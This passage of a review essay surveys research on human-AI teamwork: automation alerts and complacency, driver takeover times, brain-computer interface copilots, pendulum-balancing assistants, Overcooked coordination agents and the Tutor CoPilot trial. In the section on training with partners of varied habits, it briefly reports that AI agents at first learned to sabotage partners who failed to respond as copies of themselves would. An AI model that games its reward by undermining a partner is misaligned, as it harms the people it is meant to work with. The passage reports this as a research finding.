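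Nobody in the experiment worked without an assistant, and the software never did the task alone, so the results can't establish augmentation or complementarity. The software already had the correct status of every reading and could presumably have flagged all the problems itself. The experiment measured how well a machine can communicate what it has detected to a busy person.

Better alerts didn't improve people's understanding of the overall situation. After each scene, participants marked which readings had been critical, and those with planned alerts were no more accurate overall than the others. One participant wrote that they forgot each problem as the next came up. This does little harm if the person only has to react to alerts, but it could be dangerous if the assistant fails and the person has to carry on alone.

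### When the person only monitors

The earlier calculation of how errors compound assumed that the person monitoring the AI would stay alert, but someone who has little to do except monitor tends to lose track of the task. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a passive supervisor may not understand what has gone wrong when the automation fails, or know how to respond.

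People in aviation have known for decades that relying on autopilot can be dangerous. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985 while flying on autopilot. The pilot's reliance on the autopilot contributed to disorientation, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. More automation improves performance while everything works, but worsens it when the automation fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked automated systems by how much of the task they took over. Higher-ranked systems were associated with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with worse performance when people suddenly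 had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions, roughly the step from highlighting a wet runway to recommending an airport. At that step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although this figure seems to come from only two experiments. If the pattern holds, operators who give their system more autonomy will find its failures harder to handle.

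Most of the 18 experiments used students, and it is unclear how well the pattern carries over to complex workplaces. Critics presented data from industrial process control that they said contradicted the pattern, and Wickens and colleagues replied. Two of these critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

Leaving the choice of action to the person does not remove the risk either. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes an air traffic control simulation with two aids. The simpler one highlights pairs of aircraft on converging paths, and the more advanced one prevents the collision by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In a similar simulation with 192 people, the automation failed once. When the advanced aid failed, people who had both aids noticed about 24 seconds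 sooner than people who had only the advanced one, because the highlighting still worked. But the share of people who missed their aid's failure was 42 percentage points higher among those who had only the highlighting than among those who had only the advanced aid. People with only the highlighting had apparently stopped looking anywhere else, as some doctors fear will happen with the boxes that detection AI draws during a colonoscopy.

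### Taking back the wheel

The best recent evidence on takeovers comes from driving. Many new cars can steer and control their speed as long as the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers looked away from the road more and did more unrelated things, such as texting, when this automation was on, but their mental workload did not differ significantly from that of ordinary driving.

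More advanced systems let the driver look away, but request a takeover when the system reaches its limits. The driver then gets the whole task back at once, unlike in shared control, which combines human and AI inputs moment by moment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one large collection of results, takeover time averaged 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers on real cars, the average was only 1.1 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over directly to the road. Some drivers take far longer than average, and a warning timed for the average driver would leave them too little time.

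Experiments often give drivers seven seconds of warning, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 230 meters. Some studies suggest that this is too short. A driver who starts a takeover by touching the brake still has to understand the traffic and choose a maneuver. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning exceeded the takeover time by six seconds on average. Drivers with less warning tend to respond sooner, but they also overreact and drive worse, so a quick reaction isn't necessarily a good sign. But if the warning comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

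Liang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In an invented example, a driver watching a clear road might need two seconds to respond and a five-second buffer, so the car would give seven seconds of warning. Someone absorbed in a film in heavy traffic might need four seconds and an eight-second buffer, so the car would give twelve. The car would have to estimate these needs in advance from the traffic and from cameras and sensors that track the driver, and researchers don't yet know how large the buffer should be in each case. Like the drone assistant, the car would have to guess well what the person has and has not noticed.

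Practice can also help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers responded faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. For the same reason, airlines add faults to simulator sessions so that pilots keep practicing diagnosing problems and flying by hand.

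## Brain-controlled cursors and robot arms: human and AI steering together

In shared control, the person and the AI steer the same device together throughout, so there is no sudden handover as in a driving takeover. It is common in assistive robotics, which builds machines for people who cannot move freely, some of whom use a brain-computer interface that turns brain activity into commands. Implanted electrodes work best but require surgery. A cap of electrodes on the scalp, which records an electroencephalogram (EEG), is much safer, but its signal is so noisy that a cursor steered by it tends to wander. An AI could steer the cursor smoothly if it knew the destination, which the person knows but can't convey clearly.

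### From a noisy signal to a movement

A typical system repeats four steps for as long as the device is moving:

1. A decoder turns the person's brain signal, muscle signal or joystick movement into a command, such as "slowly left".
2. The AI estimates which target the person has in mind, using the recent commands and what it can detect of the surroundings.
3. It computes a movement toward that target.
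4. The system combines this movement with the person's command and moves the device.

The second step is called goal inference. Suppose a screen shows two targets that are equally likely at first, and the person's latest movement is three times as likely if they are aiming for the first target as for the second. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability of the first target is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A second movement that favored the first target just as strongly would raise the odds to 9:1, a probability of 90%, if its noise were independent of the first movement's. In practice, signals from consecutive moments share much of their noise, so the AI has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It must also base its estimate on the person's own commands rather than the cursor's path, because its help has already bent that path toward its guess.

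For the fourth step, the simplest method is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) u_human + a u_AI

Here u is the movement the device makes, u_human is the person's decoded command, u_AI is the movement the AI has computed, and a is the AI's share of control. When a is 0 the person has full control, and when a is 1 the device is fully autonomous. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) and *BlenDAgger* (2026), a paper on training robots through human corrections, both use this formula.

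Suppose a person wants to move a cursor to the right. Their decoded command averages +1 (one unit to the right), but noise typically shifts it by 2 units. The AI's command is a steady +1 if it correctly infers that the target is on the right, and a steady −1 if it infers that the target is on the left.

| AI's share, a | Average movement if the AI's guess is right | Average movement if its guess is wrong | Typical noise |
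|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If a is too low, most of the noise gets through and the AI barely helps, but setting it too high lets a wrong guess by the AI carry the cursor away from the target. When the AI pushes in the opposite direction to the person, the two commands cancel out at a = 0.5 and the cursor jitters on the spot. At 0.75, the person would have to push more than three times as hard as usual to turn the cursor around.

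Many systems therefore increase a when the AI is more confident about the goal, as Collier and colleagues describe. One possible rule is a = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the likelier of two targets. The AI would have no influence at 50%, half the control at 75% and four-fifths at 90%. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes computing a as the hard part, because the right value also depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how reliable the robot's own movements are.

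### The UCLA study

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025), Lee and colleagues tested shared control with an EEG cap at the University of California, Los Angeles. The participants were three people without motor impairments and a man paralyzed from the waist down. To indicate a direction, they made or attempted a particular movement, such as moving the left leg. A neural network picked out patterns in the EEG, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, converted those patterns into movement.

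EEG also picks up eye movements, so a decoder could appear to read intentions while tracking where someone was looking. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on prompts whose positions were unrelated to their meaning, so "Left Leg" might appear at the top right. Afterward, they could not reliably recover the target's position from the network's internal signals.

In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. With the AI copilot, the paralyzed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, and the others at 2.1 times theirs on average, according to the 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. (An earlier abstract, on the dataset page *Data* (2025), put his gain at 4.3-fold.)

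The second task used a robot arm to move blocks onto crosses marked on a table. According to a co-author quoted in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, the copilot inferred intent from video of the arm, the dynamics of the task, the history of control and the decoder's current output. Once the arm came within about 2.5 cm of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down the block automatically. This is closer to switching control at the right moment than to averaging two commands. The supplement to the study gives the number of successful attempts to move one block to its target:

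| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralyzed participant also moved four blocks in a prescribed order, which took about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The review reports a 93% success rate for him on this task. He did seven runs, so this presumably means that 26 of 28 blocks ended up in the right place.

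He did much better with four blocks than with one, but the rules differed. A one-block attempt ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement, and he succeeded 31% of the time. In the four-block task, he could pick up a misplaced block and try again, and he succeeded 93% of the time with much the same equipment.

The sample is too small to show how many people with paralysis would benefit. Two other paraplegic volunteers came for a single day, but the researchers could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. Other movements or mental tasks might have worked for them. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), says the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The tasks also gave the AI a short list of possible goals.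 A kitchen contains far more than eight things to reach for, and more options would make it harder for the AI to infer which one the person wants.

### What the AI could do alone

Teamwork is easier to justify with brain-controlled cursors than in diagnosis. A doctor and a diagnostic AI try to answer the same question, and the AI may be better at it. With a cursor, only the person knows which target they want, but the AI can move more steadily toward a known target. If they disagree about the goal, the person is right by definition. The remaining difficulty is working out what the person wants from a poor signal.

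The same division makes it hard to choose a fair AI-alone baseline. If researchers told the AI which target to hit, it would steer there almost perfectly, and the team would look worse than the AI alone. Outside the laboratory, though, the person would have to tell the AI the target, which is what the interface is for. If the AI knew nothing about the person's wishes, it would pick the right target one time in eight, and almost any working interface would look complementary.

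Even this second baseline depends on the scoring. In the UCLA task, an attempt succeeded if the cursor rested on the target at any point within 24 seconds, and the published rules mention no penalty for resting elsewhere first. The targets were about 8 cm from the center. An AI could therefore succeed every time without any human input, though slowly, by visiting all eight in turn and pausing for half a second at each, provided the cursor averaged about 2.6 cm per second. A fair test should penalize wrong selections because they matter in real use, for example when a robot brings the wrong medicine.

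A more practical alternative to steering together is for the person to state the goal once and let the robot do the rest. Comparing the two shows whether continuous human steering adds anything, though this alternative is not an AI-alone baseline, since a human still sets the goal. The UCLA study compared people with and without the copilot, so it demonstrates augmentation. Even its "human alone" condition included a trained neural network, without which none of the participants could have moved the cursor.

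### Thirty people in a simulated kitchen

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of dividing the work in a larger study, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs, with each person operating a robot in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to bring both partners the right food and drink. Participants gave commands with an eye tracker and an EEG cap, and could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw. The system divided the steps of the task between person and robot instead of averaging their movements.

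| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the robot | Person, by gaze | Robot, to a place the person looks at | Robot |
| Choosing the object | Person, by gaze | Person, by gaze | Person, by EEG |
| Choosing the action | Person, by EEG | Person, by EEG | Robot |
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time when successful | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |

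Both of the more automated versions clearly beat the manual one. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be luck, so the study doesn't show that shared autonomy is more reliable than full automation. But it illustrates how much "full automation" can depend on the quality of the human signal. In offline tests, the EEG decoder chose correctly between two options only 59% of the time, when chance would be 50%. A pair had to make four choices, two each. At 59% accuracy, with no chance to correct mistakes, all four would have been right in only about 12% of attempts (0.59^4).

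The pairs actually succeeded 67% of the time. The jaw clench probably explains much of this, since it let people reject wrong interpretations of the noisy EEG signal and its sensor was 96% accurate. The system also waited for three matching EEG readings in a row before acting on them.

Douglas and colleagues point out that full automation might have done better if people had chosen their meals by gaze. The versions also handled failed grasps differently. In the manual version the person had to repeat the command, in shared autonomy the robot retried once by itself, and in full automation it kept trying. The results therefore apply to these three designs and don't show how best to divide control between person and robot.

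### Losing the sense of control

People don't always want the amount of help that gives the best performance. The 2020 paper *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* noted that highly autonomous systems could outperform direct brain control, yet users preferred more control. Psychologists call the feeling of causing what happens the sense of agency.

Collier and colleagues measured how people's sense of agency changes with the AI's share of control. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm toward a small can, with the AI's share set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. As the AI's share rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control. People tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path (correlation 0.52).

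The robot in this experiment had only one possible goal, so it always headed for the right object, but participants still lost some of their sense of control. Better goal inference would presumably not prevent this, because the loss occurs whenever the arm moves in a different direction from the joystick.

In a second part of the experiment, participants could set the AI's share of control, *a*, with a dial. They kept it at or near 0.5 in 54% of attempts, near full autonomy in 20%, and at fully manual control in 5%. The dial started at 0.5 and participants did not touch it in two-thirds of the attempts, so they may not have actively preferred equal shares.

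Users with disabilities may weigh the trade-off differently from healthy volunteers. Most participants in the kitchen study preferred full automation, which they also found least tiring. But Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied with manual control, even though full autonomy took much less effort. People who depend on a robot every day may care more about doing things themselves than people who try one for an hour, but the studies also used different tasks and machines, which could explain the difference too.

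Showing people what the robot has inferred may make its help more acceptable. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people shelved and sorted objects with a robot arm that predicted their intentions. In each task, 88% preferred a version that gave feedback through pictures or sound. For shelving, 8% preferred assistance without feedback and 4% preferred unassisted control. For sorting, those two figures were reversed.

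Evidence from people's homes is still scarce. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), participants steered a mobile robot at home with electrical signals from their muscles. Shared control saved the most time when the robot had to cross several rooms and line up with distant objects, and it also made performance more consistent. When people were close to the object and had a continuous camera view, manual control was sometimes just as fast because they could see and correct any misalignment.

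### Keeping balance: a goal the AI already knows

The case for human-AI teamwork changes when the person's goal is obvious. Pilots in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up, a condition called spatial disorientation that is a leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents. An AI reading the aircraft's instruments doesn't need to infer what the pilot wants, because any pilot in that situation wants to keep the aircraft upright.

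Mannan, Hansen and colleagues (2024) simulated spatial disorientation in *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants*. Twenty people used a joystick to keep a virtual pendulum balanced on its end, and a tilt of more than 60 degrees counted as a crash. They saw the pendulum only as a rotating field of dots, half of which jumped about at random, so they could sense motion but not which way was upright. When the tilt grew dangerous, an AI assistant displayed an arrow pointing left or right. The person still did all the steering, so the AI gave real-time advice rather than sharing control.

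The researchers compared five assistants, three trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulation of the pendulum) and two trained to imitate recordings of people. At first, the reinforcement-learning assistants reduced crashes more. After the researchers retrained all five on cases where participants had disagreed with them, this advantage often disappeared or reversed. Each type of assistant had only four users per session, so the rankings are unreliable.

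People did not necessarily follow the assistants they trusted. Of the eight people who had an imitating assistant in the second session, four reported high trust in it before the retraining, compared with one of the twelve who had a reinforcement-learning assistant. Participants moved the joystick as suggested 44% of the time on average, but 53% of the time with one of the reinforcement-learning assistants and only 32% with one of the imitating assistants. These figures count any movement in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds of the arrow, so some of the agreement is coincidence.

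In the second session, 70% of participants preferred the retrained version of the assistant and 15% preferred the original, although people followed the retrained one slightly less often. Everyone used the retrained version last, so they may have preferred it only because they were more comfortable with the task by then.

In this task, the AI alone is a straightforward and very strong baseline. When two of the reinforcement-learning models controlled the pendulum themselves, they routinely brought it straight to the balance point and kept it there. A person following arrows can hardly improve on that, so the assistants could provide augmentation but had almost no room for complementarity.

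People also need time to react to the arrows. The pendulum's tilt accelerates at 600 × sin(tilt) degrees per second squared. If the pendulum is momentarily still at 15 degrees and nobody moves the joystick, its tilt almost doubles in 0.4 seconds, the reaction time that Mannan and colleagues assumed in their simulations. It reaches 60 degrees after about two-thirds of a second. More than half of the time available for a correction has therefore passed before the person responds to the arrow. An AI that moved the controls directly would avoid that delay, but the experiment tested only arrows.

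## A cooperative cooking game: matching the AI's speed to the human's

In the pendulum task, people reacted too slowly to make full use of the AI's arrows. When the AI is a partner that shares the person's space, its speed can cause a different problem, because a move helps only if it fits what the other player is doing at that moment. Researchers study such partnerships with Overcooked, a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together.

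Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version that many later experiments have reused. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out, and each delivery earns them both the same points.

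The kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks have so little space that they easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they circle a central counter and collide if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup without the other. Because the game needs two players, a human-AI pair usually has to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs to show complementarity.

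### Why practice with copies can fail

Many game-playing AIs learn by self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves and gradually favoring the moves that score well. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake usually helps the AI, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the AI picks a move that earns it 3 points against the best reply and 7 against a weaker one. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns the pair 8 points if its partner replies well but only 1 if the reply is weaker.

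Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. Two copies of an AI can settle on an arbitrary habit, such as always bringing onions to the pot from the right. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that a person who brings them from the left then puts the AI in a situation it never practiced. Carroll and colleagues saw this happen in Coordination Ring. Their self-play agents usually moved in only one direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the AI used only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

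To give the AI a more realistic partner, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate recorded human play, then trained an agent to cooperate with that model. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three types of agent. The agent trained with the human-imitating model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent and an agent trained with a varied group of AIs. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

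Speed may have been part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program with a simulated human. Much of the program's drop in score seemed to occur because it planned for a partner who moved optimally, while the simulated human was much slower. But human partners also differ from AI partners in their habits and mistakes, so isolating the effect of speed requires changing how fast an AI acts without changing how it chooses its actions.

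### One policy at two speeds

*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, a 2026 paper by Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, tested one AI at two speeds. Temporal alignment means that partners match the timing of their decisions and actions. Both studies used the same self-play policy, the learned rule that picks an action in each situation. In Study 1, the AI acted on every frame of the game, its native speed. In Study 2, it paused between actions for intervals sampled from the recorded play of human pairs.

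Participants came from the online labor platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and played 20 episodes with the same partner, earning a bonus of $0.20 for each soup their team delivered. The final samples were 62 human pairs, 91 people who played with the fast AI, and 85 who played with the slowed one. The human pairs were the baseline for both studies, and the researchers also paired the AI with a copy of itself at each speed. The table compares the average number of soups delivered.

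| | Study 1: native speed | Study 2: human speed |
|---|---|---|
| People playing with the AI | 91 | 85 |
| AI pairs compared with human pairs | AI pairs better | No detectable difference (p = 0.99) |
| Mixed pairs compared with human pairs | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.04) |
| Mixed pairs compared with AI pairs | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p = 0.03) |
| Complementarity ratio | 0.13 | 0.75 |

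The ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.75 but stayed below 1, so neither study found complementarity. The mixed pairs also did no better than two people working together. When the AI played at human speed, mixed pairs delivered about three-quarters as many soups as two people or two AIs did.

The rise in the ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that the mixed pairs improved, because slowing the AI lowered the score they had to beat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human pairs deliver 8 soups, fast AI pairs 46 and slowed AI pairs 8. A mixed pair that delivers 6 soups at both speeds would have a ratio of 0.13 in Study 1 (6/46) and 0.75 in Study 2 (6/8). Roessling and colleagues write that temporal alignment "did not improve aggregate team performance". If that means the mixed pairs delivered about the same number of soups in both studies, the fast AI pairs must have delivered nearly six times as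 many as the human pairs.

Such a large lead is conceivable. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes the software behind the experiment and a self-play agent for it. Two of these agents, each limited to acting every fifth frame, delivered about 7.5 soups per episode. A pair acting on every frame could deliver many more, although cooking time sets a limit. However, the mixed pairs' shortfall against the human pairs was statistically clearer in Study 1 than in Study 2, which is weak evidence that the mixed pairs improved somewhat. The reported ratios alone aren't enough to tell how much.

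Either way, slowing the AI removed the advantage that AI pairs had over human pairs, so if only output mattered, the best team would be two fast AIs and no human. Slowing the AI makes more sense when a person has to take part, perhaps because the AI can't do the whole job or the person wants to do some of it.

### How the players divided the work

Roessling and colleagues also report a within-team measure, which rose from 1.27 at native speed to 1.39 at human speed. They call this "complementarity" too, but it compares the team's shared score with what each member contributed, so it shows how evenly the members split the work. Unlike the complementarity ratio, it doesn't compare the team with human pairs or AI pairs.

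A value above 1 therefore doesn't show that a team did well. Roessling and colleagues don't spell out the formula, but if it divides the team's total by the larger of the two contributions, a team whose players deliver 8 and 2 soups scores 10/8, or 1.25, and a team whose players deliver 5 each scores 10/5, or 2. Any team in which both players contribute would score above 1, even if it delivered very few soups. Under this formula, the busier player's share fell from roughly 79% to 72%.

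Roles changed more clearly than this modest shift suggests. With the fast AI, people did more of every task the researchers counted than the AI did: putting onions in the pot, plating the soup and delivering it. The players specialized when the AI was slowed: it contributed more to placing onions, while people concentrated on plating and delivery.

The AI probably contributed less when it could act more often because it was trained in games where both partners always made decisions at the same rate. When a person acts only once for every several AI actions, the AI in effect has a partner who barely moves, and it may keep waiting for that person to clear the way or finish a step. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge that human timing was outside the policy's training, and suggest training future policies with partners of many speeds. Their experiment shows that this policy worked poorly with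 slower partners, but a fast AI trained with slow partners might not need to slow down.

A better division of labor doesn't necessarily raise a team's score. In a smaller study that McDonald and Gonzalez ran on the same platform, 23 people played 20 episodes with an AI and gradually took over more of the deliveries, but their teams' scores didn't change significantly. The 18 human pairs improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the AI could do most of the work without help, so any learning by the people didn't show in the scores.

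The comparison between the two speeds also has weaknesses. The studies recruited separate samples, so the people who played with the slowed AI may have differed from those who played with the fast one. Exclusions could have added to these differences. Roessling and colleagues excluded participants who had missing data, did not complete all the episodes or did not carry out the basic cooking steps, which removed about 10% of recruits in Study 1, 22% in Study 2 and 45% in the human-pair condition. If weaker players were more likely to be excluded, the human baseline may be too high.

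The slowed AI also matched only the general rhythm of human play. Its pauses came from other people's games, so they couldn't reflect what its current partner was doing. A human cook might hurry when a soup is ready and wait when someone needs to pass. An AI that adjusted its timing this way might do better than one that just acts less often.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, changed the rules so that both players moved simultaneously, because the AI's superhuman speed could otherwise dominate the score. Large language models can instead be too slow. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports that the game couldn't be played in real time when such a model chose every action.

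### Training an AI to adapt to its partner

An AI that plays at the right speed can still have the wrong habits. One remedy is to train it with partners with varied habits. Sarkar and colleagues generated these partners by rewarding each new AI for playing well with itself and badly with the AIs they had already trained. At first this encouraged sabotage. An AI could make an odd opening move, such as putting a plate in a strange place, and stop cooperating if its partner didn't respond as a copy of itself would. The researchers discouraged this by sometimes switching the AI to a cooperative partner partway through a game without warning, so that sabotage no longer increased its reward.

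They then trained one agent on the collection of habits and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent. Most participants' play resembled the self-play habit more than any other in the collection, but nobody followed a single habit throughout. The self-play agent may therefore have failed more because it couldn't cope when people departed from the plan it expected than because they had an entirely different plan.

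In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied kitchens and partners. They then had 73 people play a short game with each of six agents. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in the test kitchens and four of the other five agents had. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

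An AI can also work out its partner's strategy during the game. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) starts with a set of strategies learned from recorded AI games. It predicts what a partner using each strategy would do next, compares the predictions with what the partner actually does, and gives more weight to the strategies whose predictions were accurate. After each update, it redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among all the strategies, so none is ever ruled out.

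This sharing matters when people change their minds. Suppose there are two possible strategies, and each action the partner takes is three times as likely under one as under the other. After 50 actions that point to the first strategy, an agent without sharing would need about 50 pointing the other way before it changed its estimate. If it shared out 10% of the weight at every step, it would need only about three, but a few unusual moves could then mislead it.

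In a study with 119 participants, teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. The researchers had slowed all the agents to a human pace, since people took only three or four actions in the time the game allowed ten. They warn that the slower pace may have made it harder for the agents to plan ahead, which is another possible drawback of matching human speed.

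People also adapt to the AI. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw players learn the AI's fixed route to the serving counter and keep out of its way. When both partners adapt, it can help, but it can also leave them repeatedly switching plans to match each other.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, trained an agent for this situation. In their version of the game, a team can make any of three salads, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. The players therefore have to agree on a recipe without talking. Training has three stages:

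1. The researchers design simple partners that don't adapt.
2. A second group of AIs learns to cooperate with these fixed partners, and so learns to adapt to them.
3. The final agent learns to cooperate with the second group, whose policies no longer change.

The second group mostly learned to wait and see which recipe its partner chose. Two waiting players can get stuck, so the final agent learned to choose first. It committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of episodes in which both players could make every salad.

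Training in stages also stops the AIs from developing private signals with each other. Agents trained together succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but in only 18.75% with unfamiliar ones. The performance of agents trained in stages dropped far less with new partners.

Biswas and colleagues then tested the final agent with 25 people, who played ten episodes with it and ten with PACE, an earlier agent designed to identify what kind of partner it has. Teams with the new agent delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate with the new agent tended to rise over the five episodes of a round, while the rate with PACE stayed flat. Much of the gain probably comes from the training method, because in simulations the same method raised PACE's success rate with adaptive AI partners from 56% to 83%. The human study was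 small, though, and compared only two agents.

### Comparisons with human pairs and AI pairs

Most of this research asks which AI is the best partner, and a better partner doesn't have to produce a complementary team. The studies with evidence on at least one of the two baselines give this picture:

| Study | Mixed pairs compared with human pairs | Mixed pairs compared with AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
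| Carroll and colleagues | Better in some kitchens | Better in one setting, but only with a simulated human |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 3.68, against 3.25 for people with an expert human partner | No AI-pair score in the human test |
| Roessling and colleagues, human speed | Worse | Worse |
| Biswas and colleagues | No human pairs in the reported comparison | 79.6% success, against 100% for AIs that had trained together |

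None of these studies shows a team with a real human beating both baselines. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, the human-AI team scored 1.13 times as high as a team with an expert human partner, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). The study has no score for two AIs, so this result doesn't establish complementarity. In the salad game, the AI pairs that trained together already succeed every time, so no mixed pair could have a higher success rate. A test of complementarity there would need a measure with room for improvement, such as the time per dish.

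The AI-pair baseline is hard to beat partly because many agents do well by working independently. Paleja and colleagues built a kitchen that rewards sharing ingredients. A pair running a simple program that shared ingredients scored 408, and a pair running one that worked separately scored 306. Agents trained with a popular existing method scored about as well as the separate workers, and people who played with those agents could not do much better. In a 50-person study, no human-AI team matched the simple sharing program, even when players could edit the AI's rules between games.

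## Live conversation: tutoring, customer support and persuasion

People in a text chat take turns, unlike two cooks in Overcooked, who act at the same time, so a tutor or support agent has a few moments to check an AI's suggestion before replying. In large trials in tutoring and customer support, an AI suggested messages and a person decided what to send, but none of these trials included an AI working alone. Experiments on persuasion included AI working alone but no human-AI teams.

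### Tutor CoPilot: asking for help in the middle of a lesson

When a student gets a math problem wrong, a good tutor works out what the student misunderstood and asks a question that exposes it. Inexperienced tutors often give away the answer or type a stock phrase such as "Please try again". Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a tool that suggests better replies during the lesson. The tutors worked for FEV Tutor, an American company that taught by text chat with a shared whiteboard. The tool works like this:

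1. The tutor clicks a button in the chat window, usually while the student is attempting a problem or just afterward.
2. The software collects the lesson topic and the ten most recent messages, and replaces names with placeholders.
3. It sends these to GPT-4 with instructions based on how experienced teachers reasoned aloud about students' mistakes.
4. The tutor sees three suggested replies that follow different teaching strategies, and can open a list of seven more options.
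5. The tutor sends a suggestion, edits it, asks for a new version, picks another strategy or ignores them all.

Suppose a student says that 0.35 is greater than 0.4 because 35 is greater than 4. The AI might give the tutor three options: ask how the student compared the numbers, hint at the tenths place, or offer an easier comparison, such as 0.3 and 0.4. A tutor who remembers that this student hates explaining things could choose the easier comparison. The AI can't take that into account if it sees only the last ten messages.

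Wang and colleagues let tutors choose the strategy partly because, in their earlier work, language models that chose their own tended to repeat the same few, while experienced teachers used a wider range.

The tool's speed mattered even in turn-based conversation. In the first pilot, it took more than 30 seconds to respond, which frustrated the tutors. The team fixed the delay before starting the trial.

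### What access to the tool changed

The trial ran from late March to mid-May 2024 and included 783 tutors, 388 of whom had access to Tutor CoPilot. The tutors taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 who had all scored below grade level on a state test. The platform matched students with whichever tutor was available, so a student could have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next.

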